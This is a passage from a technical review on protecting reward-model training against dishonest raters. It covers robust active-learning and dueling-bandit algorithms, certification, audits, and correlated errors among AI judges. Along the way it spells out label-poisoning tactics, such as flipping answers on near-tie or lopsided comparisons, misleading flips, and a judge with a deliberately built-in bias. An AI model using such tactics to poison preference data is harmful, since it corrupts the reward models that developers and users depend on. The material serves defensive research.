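These results concern a single number, but a reward model has to learn many things at once. Dhagat and colleagues also consider a questioner who must learn M separate yes-or-no facts and can ask about only one at a time. The liar can use every lie on the same fact, so a fixed list needs (2k + 1) × M questions to tolerate k lies. An adaptive questioner can ask about each fact k + 1 times and ask again only where the answers conflict, which takes at most (k + 1) × M + k questions. For ten facts and five lies, this is 65 questions instead of 110.

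Adaptive questioning nearly halves the work, but a liar can still concentrate on one fact. With 1,000 facts, an adaptive questioner can tolerate only about 0.1% false answers, and a fixed list about 0.05%. These limits are probably too pessimistic for reward models, because real replies differ in many features and one comparison can help to check another. Still, they suggest that a smaller share of lies can corrupt some part of a system when it has more to learn.

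The liar game also assumes that honest answers are always true. When honest raters disagree, a contradiction no longer proves that anyone lied, and a questioner who discarded three answers at every contradiction would make little progress.

### Discarding the right answer for good

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, study a learner that must allow for honest disagreement. Examples arrive one at a time at random, and the learner decides immediately whether to ask for a yes-or-no label. It tries to find the best hypothesis, or rule for predicting labels, in a given set. In preference learning, each example would be a pair of replies, and each hypothesis would be a way of scoring them.

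The standard method, RobustCAL, keeps all the hypotheses that still look plausible and asks about an example only if they disagree on it. From time to time, it discards any hypothesis whose error rate exceeds the lowest by more than a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. This saves a lot of labels, but if false labels lead the method to discard the best hypothesis, later honest labels can't bring it back.

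A passive learner, which labels every example and picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors, does recover. Let n be the number of examples it has seen, R* the error rate of the best hypothesis, and C the total corruption. Each example adds to C the most that the adversary could be changing the chance of a "yes" at that moment, so if 5% of raters always lie, each example adds at most 0.05. As long as C is below n/8, the passive learner's error rate exceeds R* by at most

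8 × (C/n) × R*

plus terms that shrink as n grows. If R* is 10% and C/n is 2%, for example, the corruption adds at most 1.6 percentage points. If the adversary stops after a while, C stays fixed as n grows, and the effect fades to nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove the difference with a small counterexample. The table illustrates it with numbers that meet their conditions. There are three kinds of example and two hypotheses, A and B.

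| Share of examples | True chance of "yes" | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 50% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 100% | Yes | No |
| 35% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

A is wrong 32% of the time and B 33%. The adversary lowers the chance of a "yes" on the first kind of example from 50% to about 47% by falsifying only about 2% of all labels. A then appears to be wrong 34% of the time and B 31%. After enough examples, RobustCAL discards A. Only B is left, so no disagreement can arise and the learner never asks another question. The passive learner also picks B for a while, but it returns to A once it has seen about four times as many examples as the adversary corrupted.

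The adversary in this example lied only about cases on which honest people split evenly, where lies are hardest to detect. Those lies caused harm in the second kind of example, where everyone agrees and nobody lied.

### Two ways to repair the learner

The simpler repair is to widen the margin by half the share of examples on which the two hypotheses disagree, as Chen and colleagues do. A and B disagree on 65% of examples, so the margin grows by 32.5 percentage points. B's false lead of 3 points is then much too small to eliminate A, so the learner keeps asking about the examples on which A and B disagree.

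This works if, at every checkpoint, C is at most an eighth of the number of examples so far. The condition resembles the liar game in which the limit on lies holds at every moment. The repaired learner then has the same kind of accuracy guarantee as the passive one, but the number of labels it uses grows with R* × n instead of n. The saving is small in the example above, where even the best hypothesis is often wrong, and large when the best hypothesis rarely errs.

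If a steady 5% of the raters lie, the adaptive and passive learners can both recover, with similar guarantees. Both tolerate about the same share of false answers, but that share is a smaller number for the adaptive learner because it collects fewer labels.

A wider margin doesn't help if the adversary falsifies every label at the start and then stops. For this case, Chen and colleagues designed CALruption, an algorithm that never completely discards a hypothesis. It asks about an example with high probability if the hypotheses the example would separate all look promising, and with lower but nonzero probability if one of them looks poor. It weights each answer by the inverse of the probability of asking, so rarely asked questions still carry their full weight on average.

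CALruption works in stages, each four times as long as the one before, and bases its estimates mostly on the latest stage. A hypothesis that looked bad because of early lies therefore gets a new chance when honest labels arrive. The final error exceeds R* by something on the order of

ε + C/n

where ε is the accuracy the developer asked for. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about (R*)² × n + C labels. With 100,000 examples, an R* of 10% and a C of 500, this is about 1,500 labels, of which 500 are the price of tolerating the corruption.

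Chen and colleagues count every example in n, including those the learner never asked about, and they count the corruption on all of them in C. Suppose a learner sees 100,000 examples and asks for labels on 2,000 of them, and 5% of raters always lie. About 100 of the labels will be false, which is only 0.1% of n, but C can be as high as 5,000, or 5% of n. The guarantee would then allow for about 5,000 extra labels, more than twice the 2,000 the learner was going to request. It is therefore much less useful against raters who always lie than against a burst of lies that ends.

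CALruption also needs more unlabelled examples than the passive learner. Ignoring constants again, it needs about 1/ε², while the passive learner needs R*/ε² + 1/ε. If ε and R* are both 1%, that is 10,000 examples compared with 200. This may not matter much for chatbots, because a language model can write extra replies with little computation, as long as nobody has to read them.

The constants are a bigger problem. For an ε of 0.1, the theorem requires more than 70 million unlabelled examples, so it describes how data requirements grow, but a team can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. The algorithm also has to keep track of every hypothesis, which isn't feasible for a neural network. The adversary has to fix the pattern of corruption before the process begins. Chen and colleagues leave open the case of an adversary who reacts to the learner, as a rater who plans ahead would.

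### Giving less weight to surprising questions

RCDB, the dueling bandit algorithm of Di and colleagues, allows for an adversary who reacts. In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks two options, and the adversary sees the pair and the honest answer before deciding whether to flip the answer. The adversary can flip up to C answers in total. Each option's score is a weighted sum of d features, as in a simple reward model.

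RCDB limits how far any single answer can move the estimates. For each comparison, it calculates an uncertainty u, which is high if earlier comparisons reveal little about the difference between these two options. It then gives the answer a weight of

min(1, α/u)

when fitting the scores. The influence of an answer is roughly its weight times u, so no answer can have an influence greater than α, and C lies together can't exceed α × C. Di and colleagues set α to about √d/C. All the lies together then add an error of about √d, which is similar to the error that honest disagreement causes anyway.

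With 25 features and up to 100 lies, for example, α is 0.05. An answer to an unfamiliar comparison, with a u of 0.5, gets a tenth of the normal weight. Once enough similar comparisons have brought u down to 0.05, answers get their full weight. A lie on the first question, which wrecked the halving search, would therefore count for little. But honest early answers count for little too, so the system learns more slowly.

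The system picks the pair with the highest total of estimated scores and an uncertainty bonus, so it asks about unfamiliar pairs more often but gives each answer about them less weight.

Di and colleagues prove that the total regret grows no faster than

(d√T + dC) / κ

leaving out logarithms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. The lies add a separate term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With 25 features and a million rounds, the two terms are equal when C is 1,000, so the system can absorb false answers in about 0.1% of rounds before they dominate the bound.

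If the liars supply a steady share of the answers, C grows with T, and so does the regret. The bound on the average loss per round is then at least d times that share, ignoring constants. For a reward model with 4,000 features, a share of 0.1% would bring the bound to 4, which is the most the system could lose in a round, so the bound would provide no protection.

Dividing by κ greatly increases the regret bound when some pairs are very lopsided. If honest raters would agree 98% of the time on the most lopsided pair, 1/κ is about 51. Di and colleagues' second algorithm, for the Bradley–Terry model, removes κ from the main term of the regret but not from the term for lies. An attacker can wait for lopsided pairs, where the curve is nearly flat and a small change in the answers implies a large change in the scores.

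### The part of the cost that adaptivity doesn't cause

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than this in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. To see why lies must add about d × C to the learner's loss, suppose there are d options, one best and the rest equally good. The adversary makes every answer involving the best option look like a coin toss until that option has appeared in C comparisons. After d × C/4 rounds, at least half of the options have appeared fewer than C times. If the best option is one of these, every answer so far has looked like a coin toss, so the learner can't have identified it.

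This argument applies to every way of choosing pairs, including random selection, so adaptivity isn't the cause of the worst-case harm from C lies. However, the proof turns score gaps into probabilities using a straight line instead of the Bradley–Terry curve.

RCDB requires the developer to know the number of lies, C, or at least an upper limit on it. The guarantee fails if the real number is higher than the limit. Setting the limit at √T barely weakens the guarantee, because the regret from lies is then no larger than the regret from ordinary learning. A higher limit increases the regret bound even if nobody lies. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable against an attacker who sees the system's choices. The online RLHF defence of Yang, Lyu and colleagues also requires the developer to know such a limit.

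In simulations, Di and colleagues compared RCDB with three other dueling bandit algorithms over 2,000 rounds. There were 32 options with five features, and the attacker could flip 45 answers, or about 2%. They tried four attacks:

- **Greedy:** flip the first 45 answers.
- **Random:** flip answers at random until the 45 are used up.
- **Adversarial:** flip only answers that agree with the true preference, and leave honest mistakes alone.
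- **Misleading:** make one poor option win every comparison it appears in.

RCDB had the lowest regret under the greedy and random attacks and also performed well under the other two. The adversarial attack did much more damage than random flips because the learner saw only wrong answers at first. The CoLSTIM algorithm was RCDB's closest competitor under the greedy and random attacks but was the easiest to fool with the misleading attack. When the number of flips increased from 20 to 200 under the greedy attack, RCDB's regret rose roughly linearly, as the theory predicts.

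The researchers tuned the other algorithms separately for each attack, which makes RCDB's results more impressive, although RCDB was given the number of lies. All four algorithms choose their comparisons adaptively, so the test shows that weighting helps an adaptive system but does not compare such a system with random selection.

Weighting also helps when a system can't ask the same question twice. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that gets only one answer about each sequence of actions it tries, so it can't remove lies by repeating questions. The learner fixes the weight of each answer before the answer arrives, so a liar can't raise that weight by choosing what to say.

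### Guarantees for individual predictions

A developer may care less about total regret than about whether they can rely on a particular prediction. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* describes a learner that certifies some of its predictions. A certified prediction is always correct if the adversary has corrupted no more than a share η of the data, even if the whole attack was aimed at that prediction.

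The adaptive version goes through a pool of m examples in order:

1. Keep every hypothesis that has made at most η × m mistakes on the labels so far.
2. Ask for the next example's label only if these hypotheses disagree about it.
3. At the end, certify a prediction only if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it.

If honest labels are always right, the best hypothesis can be wrong only on corrupted labels, of which there are at most η × m, so it is never eliminated. This guarantee holds even if the adversary watches the learner and decides which labels to corrupt along the way.

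In the halving example, where w is 0.30, suppose the pool contains 1,000 questions and η is 5%, so the learner tolerates 50 false answers. Whatever the adversary does within that limit, the learner can certify the answer to any question with x below about 0.20 or above about 0.40. If nobody lies, it asks for about a third of the labels. With a limit of five false answers, it would ask for about 65 labels and leave a much narrower range of x uncertified.

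Even with all 1,000 labels, a passive learner couldn't guarantee a larger certified region in general. The adaptive learner therefore tolerates the same number of lies with fewer labels, so lies can make up a larger share of the answers it receives. It achieves this by being much more cautious than the halving search, which needs only ten questions but tolerates no lies.

This is hard to use for preferences mainly because it assumes that honest labels are always right. An extension allows for honest errors, but its guarantee is weaker because the learner can certify a wrong prediction if every hypothesis with a low error rate makes the same mistake.

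### Limits on an attacker who watches and adapts

The methods so far guarantee that a learner will end up near the truth. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the most damage any attacker could do to a given learner. Their learner updates its parameters after each data point. Each point has a fixed probability, such as 5%, of coming from an attacker who knows the learner's current parameters and whole history. This is a reasonable model of a dishonest minority among randomly chosen raters, except that the attacker can invent the whole data point within certain limits, while a rater can change only the answer.

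In the simplest case, the learner estimates an average by moving its estimate a little towards each new value. An attacker who supplies 5% of the values, and always sends a value 1 unit above the true average, will eventually shift the estimate by about 0.05. The attacker could also change tactics as the estimate moves, and testing a few such tactics can't rule out one that shifts the estimate further.

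Bose and colleagues get around this by assigning a number to every possible state of the learner. At each step, they add the damage in the current state to the expected change in this number. They then find the largest value this sum can take for any state and any move by the attacker. Over a long period, the changes in the number cancel out, so the average damage can't exceed that largest value. Any assignment of numbers gives a valid limit, so they search for the one that gives the lowest limit.

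A developer can also use the result to design the learner. Bose and colleagues choose settings such as the step size and the penalty on large weights to keep both the ordinary error and the worst-case limit low. In tests on image classification with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, every attack they tried did less damage than the calculated limit.

They also tested the method on reward learning with HelpSteer, an open dataset of scored chatbot replies. The language model BERT turned each prompt and reply into features, from which a linear reward model learned to predict helpfulness or correctness scores. Badly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable to attackers who adapted to it, and the calculated limits correctly showed that those settings were risky.

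The reward model in this test was much simpler than those developers use for chatbots, and it learned from scores for single replies instead of comparisons. More importantly for adaptive selection, the learner didn't choose its own data. The honest data came from the same source whatever the attacker did, so a false score could change the model's parameters but not the next question. For a system that picks its own comparisons, the calculation would have to include the selection rule, because each lie would also affect which questions honest raters answer.

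## What can a team that collects comparisons do, and what does it give up?

A team worried about dishonest raters could draw every comparison at random, so that no answer affects the next question. In some published experiments this would have required no extra answers, while in others the team would have needed several times as many. The team may be able to avoid many of those extra answers by choosing comparisons in large batches, mixing in some random ones, controlling who answers what, and having other raters check a sample. Researchers have tested few of these measures against raters who lie. Repeating questions helps little when the raters are AI models that make the same mistakes.

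### What adaptive selection buys

The largest savings from selection alone have come from rules that pair a good reply with a bad one. Melikidze and colleagues built one dataset per selection rule from the same roughly 60,000 prompts, then trained a language model and a reward model on each dataset. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each dataset added to benchmark scores. Gaps of less than 0.8 points between language models, or 2 points between reward models, could be due to chance.

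| How the rule chose pairs | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Probable best reply against probable worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap under optimistic assumptions | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Small model against large model, with no rater | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With the two rules designed to find large quality gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better language model than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models benefited less, because they needed about 40,000 adaptively chosen pairs to match the full dataset, or about a third fewer. The other two adaptive rules did worse than random selection for language models and no better for reward models.

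The rule in the last row always compares a very small model with a much larger one from the same family, and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. Language models trained on these comparisons did well, which suggests that large quality gaps matter more than adaptivity for training them. The reward model trained on them was poor, probably because the replies came from only two models. A team could try choosing such pairings in advance from a wider range of models and having raters judge them, so that dishonest raters could not influence which replies are compared.

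*Random Is Hard to Beat* found no such saving in online DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its adaptive rule did not consistently make the trained model's replies win more often than random selection did, and each round took about 20 times as long. The adaptive rule did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful replies, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, while adaptive selection barely changed it.

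The two studies used similar rules but got different results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* picks prompts on which the model is unsure what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, so it also selects lopsided pairs. The pool of replies probably matters more than the rule. Melikidze and colleagues drew on thirty models of very different ability, so some replies were much better than others. In online DPO, one model writes all the replies, and they tend to be closer in quality. A team that compares its own model's replies may therefore lose little by choosing at random, while a team with a varied pool could lose a lot.

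Asghari and colleagues' online version with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving they reported. A team that stopped choosing pairs adaptively but kept retraining the model would keep some of that saving, but retraining would still let earlier answers affect later questions.

### Choosing comparisons before the answers arrive

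A team can look for informative comparisons without basing its choices on the latest answers. Du and colleagues use a model fitted to earlier data to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its answers. They tested several designs on archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with AI judges supplying most of the answers. They mainly measured regret, the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to human votes.

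Choosing batches with a D-optimal design instead of at random reduced regret from 0.0049 to 0.0025. The learned reward predicted about 58% of human choices with either method, so the practical benefit may be small.

A dishonest rater can corrupt the answers in such a batch but can't change its questions. Larger batches also give raters fewer chances to influence later batches. If a team collects 20,000 answers in batches of 64, it updates its choice of questions more than 300 times, compared with nine times for batches of 2,000. With larger batches, however, the system keeps asking about replies from an outdated model. Asghari and colleagues note that the benefit of retraining grows as the rounds get shorter.

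### Which measures have faced dishonest raters?

Other measures still let raters' answers influence which comparisons are chosen next, but limit how much any one rater can exploit this. The table lists the test that comes closest to each measure.

| Measure | Closest test | Did anyone give false answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing selection rules | Classifiers facing planted examples | No |
| Several raters per comparison | Image labelling with one deliberate liar | Yes, but the system also had other defences |
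| Randomised assignment | Peer review with a simulated malicious reviewer | No, the reviewer only tried to get a chosen paper |
| Keeping a rater's answers from choosing their next questions | None found | No |
| Limits on each rater | Simulated vote rigging on Chatbot Arena | Yes, in simulation |
| Audits by other raters | Image labelling with one deliberate liar | Yes, but the system also had other defences |

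### Mixing in random comparisons

Random comparisons continue to collect answers in areas that an adaptive search would otherwise abandon. In the halving search with 990 answers, 50 lies were enough to move the estimate from 0.30 to 0.50. Suppose the developer instead uses 200 of the answers for random values of x and asks each of the ten halving questions 79 times. Forty lies can reverse the result of the first question and send the search into the wrong half. But about 40 of the random questions fall between 0.30 and 0.50, and honest raters answer them correctly. If the developer fits the estimate to all the answers, those 40 lies waste the later halving questions but leave the estimate near 0.30. Moving it to 0.50 takes about 60 lies, compared with 101 if every question is random.

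This protection is modest, but it requires relatively few extra answers. If an answer to an adaptively chosen comparison gives as much information as ten answers to random ones, choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random lowers the total information by 18%. The team can make up for that by collecting about 22% more answers. Choosing every comparison at random would require ten times as many.

The evidence for mixing comes from the planted-example attack in *Adversarial Learning*, which involved no false labels. On simple two-dimensional data, random selection withstood the attack but ended up less accurate than mixtures of uncertainty-based selection and a second adaptive rule. Under attack, the system did better the more often it used the second rule, up to 75% of the time. Without an attack, the proportions made little difference.

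Each result averages only ten trials with a simple classifier. The paper also describes mixing uncertainty-based selection with random selection, but it discusses results only for the mixture of two adaptive rules. The argument for adding random comparisons to guard against lying raters therefore depends mainly on reasoning like the halving example.

### Asking several raters

Suppose 5% of raters are malicious and always give the false answer, while honest raters are unanimous. A single randomly chosen rater gives the false answer 5% of the time. If five raters vote, at least three have to be malicious for the false answer to win. The chance of that is

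10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%.

This figure holds only if the team draws the five raters independently. If the malicious raters all log on at the same hour and make up 30% of the people working then, they win about 16% of that hour's votes. If the team sends each comparison to five people at the same contracting firm, and one firm in twenty is malicious, malicious raters again win 5% of the votes.

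Majority voting also protects less when honest raters disagree. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer reply A and malicious raters always pick B. A single answer then favours B 43% of the time, up from 40% without the malicious raters. A majority of five favours B 37% of the time, up from 32%. Voting therefore increases the malicious raters' effect from three percentage points to about five. Rules that select near-ties produce many comparisons like this. The team can avoid the problem by training on all five answers instead of only the majority choice.

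A team can ask five raters about only the most influential comparisons and one rater about the rest. If it has 1,000 questions and asks five raters about 100 of them, it needs 1,400 answers, compared with 5,000 if five raters answered everything. To find the most influential comparisons, it can calculate how much each possible answer would change the scores and the next questions. In the halving search, this method identifies the first question as the most influential.

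Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, take the opposite approach and collect one label per item. Their method uses items with known answers to estimate each labeller's accuracy, then gives the most uncertain items to the most accurate labellers, up to each person's capacity. They prove that this minimizes the highest expected error on any item, provided that errors are more likely on harder items and from less accurate labellers. In most of their tests, the method's accuracy was the highest or close to it.

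Those labellers made mistakes but weren't trying to deceive anyone. A malicious rater who answered the known items correctly would be the only person to answer the most uncertain comparisons, where lies are hard to detect.

### Controlling who answers what

Randomised assignment makes it harder for raters to reach the comparisons they want to falsify. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, deal with a similar problem at academic conferences, where a reviewer may misstate their interests to get a friend's or rival's paper. Their method has three steps:

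1. Score how well each reviewer suits each paper.
2. Find the assignment probabilities that give the best expected match, without letting any reviewer's chance of getting any paper exceed a cap.
3. Draw an actual assignment with those probabilities, while keeping every reviewer's workload within its limit.

On data from a 2018 machine learning conference, a cap of 50% preserved 90.8% of the best possible match quality. The method could also keep reviewers with close ties off the same paper without reducing match quality further. That would help protect a panel of five raters from collusion, if the team knows which raters have close ties.

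A 50% cap on any rater's chance of getting a given comparison would be too loose for most preference data, because a rater who got half of the useful comparisons could still do a lot of damage. Many comparisons don't need a particular expert, so the team can assign them at random. With 100 interchangeable raters, each would have a 1% chance of getting any given comparison, with almost no loss of quality. Medical or legal questions may have only a few suitable raters, so a low cap would send some of those questions to people who know less. The team also has to limit how often raters can skip questions.

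Hiding the selection rule and the system's current estimates should also make planning harder, at least until raters learn how the system responds.

A team can also keep a rater's answers from affecting which questions that rater gets next. It could divide the raters into two groups and use each group's answers to select questions for the other. In the weather example, lying about the first bet would then only have lost the participant money.

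The team gives up little by doing this when it wants one reward model for everyone, since anyone's answers can guide the search. It works badly when the team wants to learn each person's tastes, because the questions would be based on someone else's. It also does little against malicious raters, who can still misdirect the questions that others receive. Accomplices in different groups can also steer questions to each other.

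### Limiting each rater's influence

A cap on each rater's share of the answers keeps one fast worker from dominating the data. A cap on each rater's weight matters when the system gives some raters' answers more weight than others'. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from conflicting labels and weights the preference data accordingly. The method assumes that each comparison has a true answer, so it could score a sincere rater with unusual tastes as unreliable, and liars as reliable if they outnumber honest raters on the comparisons they share.

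Capping each rater at 5% of the total weight would have stopped the patient attacker who earned 71% of it, but the team would need at least 20 raters. Someone with eleven accounts could still control more than half of the weight, so the team also has to check identities. The cap would also limit the influence of the most careful raters.

### Auditing a random sample

To audit a rater, the team draws some of their finished comparisons at random and sends them to other people. Suppose honest raters agree with one another on 78% of such comparisons, but this rater agrees with the others on only 140 of 200, or 70%. The standard error is

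√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.029

so the result is about 2.7 standard errors low. Only about one honest rater in 300 would do this badly by chance.

Each lie lowers the chance of agreement from 78% to 22%, so a shortfall of eight percentage points suggests the rater lied on about 14% of comparisons. If they had lied on only 2%, the shortfall would be about one point, and the team would need to audit around 10,000 comparisons to detect it with the same confidence.

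Audits can be much more sensitive if the team knows which topics to check. Suppose a rater reverses every honest answer about one company. In an audit of 20 comparisons about that company, the rater would agree with the others on about four, while an honest rater would agree on about sixteen. The team could look for such topics by refitting the reward model without each rater's answers and checking where the scores change most.

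A developer who selects comparisons adaptively also needs to audit the reward itself on randomly chosen comparisons. In the halving search, the nine honest answers after the lie were all consistent with an estimate of 0.50. If the developer asked 50 random questions, about ten would fall between 0.30 and 0.50, and honest answers to those would all contradict the estimate. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes a related check where the developer looks for new data that lower a model's accuracy on clean examples. That check requires some answers that the developer already trusts. The review also points out that a stronger attack may be easier to detect.

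Checking each of 50 raters with 200 second opinions takes 10,000 answers, half of the 20,000 that adaptive selection saved for reward models in the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues. Audits can also do harm if the team discards every rater who fails. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some raters who fail will be honest people with minority views, so the team should look at their answers before removing anyone.

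### When the raters are AI models

AI raters make repetition cheap, but their errors often coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is about

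k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

On the main dataset, the correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

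The problem can be worse with stronger models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to a group of six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority was right less often than the majority of the three frontier models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

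Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the judges' shared mistakes. A team could also use these answers to discover a bias that someone had deliberately built into a judge, although neither study tested that. Frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from one provider, so choosing judges from different providers isn't enough.

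The way a team selects comparisons can add to the problem. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Du and colleagues started with a reward model whose regret was 8.9 thousandths. Adding answers to the comparisons the model was least certain about raised its regret to 13.4, while adding answers to random comparisons lowered it to 4.9. Their own design, which avoids comparisons where a judge's bias would look like a human preference, lowered it to 2.0.

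That design needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI answers to learn how the AI judges differed from people. In a simulation with too little earlier data, it did worse than a simpler design that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons. AI judges can therefore reduce the number of human answers a team needs, but the team still has to collect enough to learn where the judges go wrong.
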